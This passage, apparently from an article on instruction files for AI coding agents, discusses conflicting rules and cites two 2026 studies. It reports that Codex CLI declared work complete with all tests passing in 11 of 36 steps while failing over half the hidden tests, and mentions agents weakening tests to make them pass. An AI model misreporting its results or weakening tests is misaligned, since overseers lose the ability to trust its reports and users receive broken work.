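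Two rules in Dhuri's file clashed. One required agents to add idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. The other required them to do exactly what the task specified, and the tasks didn't specify keys. Codex CLI added the keys. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed. Its own tests had passed, but it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. The 11 steps came from only four projects, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

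Few projects seem to have tried the most obvious instruction, which is to forbid agents from weakening a test to make it pass. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found this rule in only 4.9% of the instruction files that have rules about writing tests. A language model counted them, so the figure is approximate.

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) advises against repeating rules that a linter already enforces, because they add little and can distract the agent from more important ones. The shop's file would be more useful if it included a rule that no linter could enforce, such as "If a price is missing, do not show a total."
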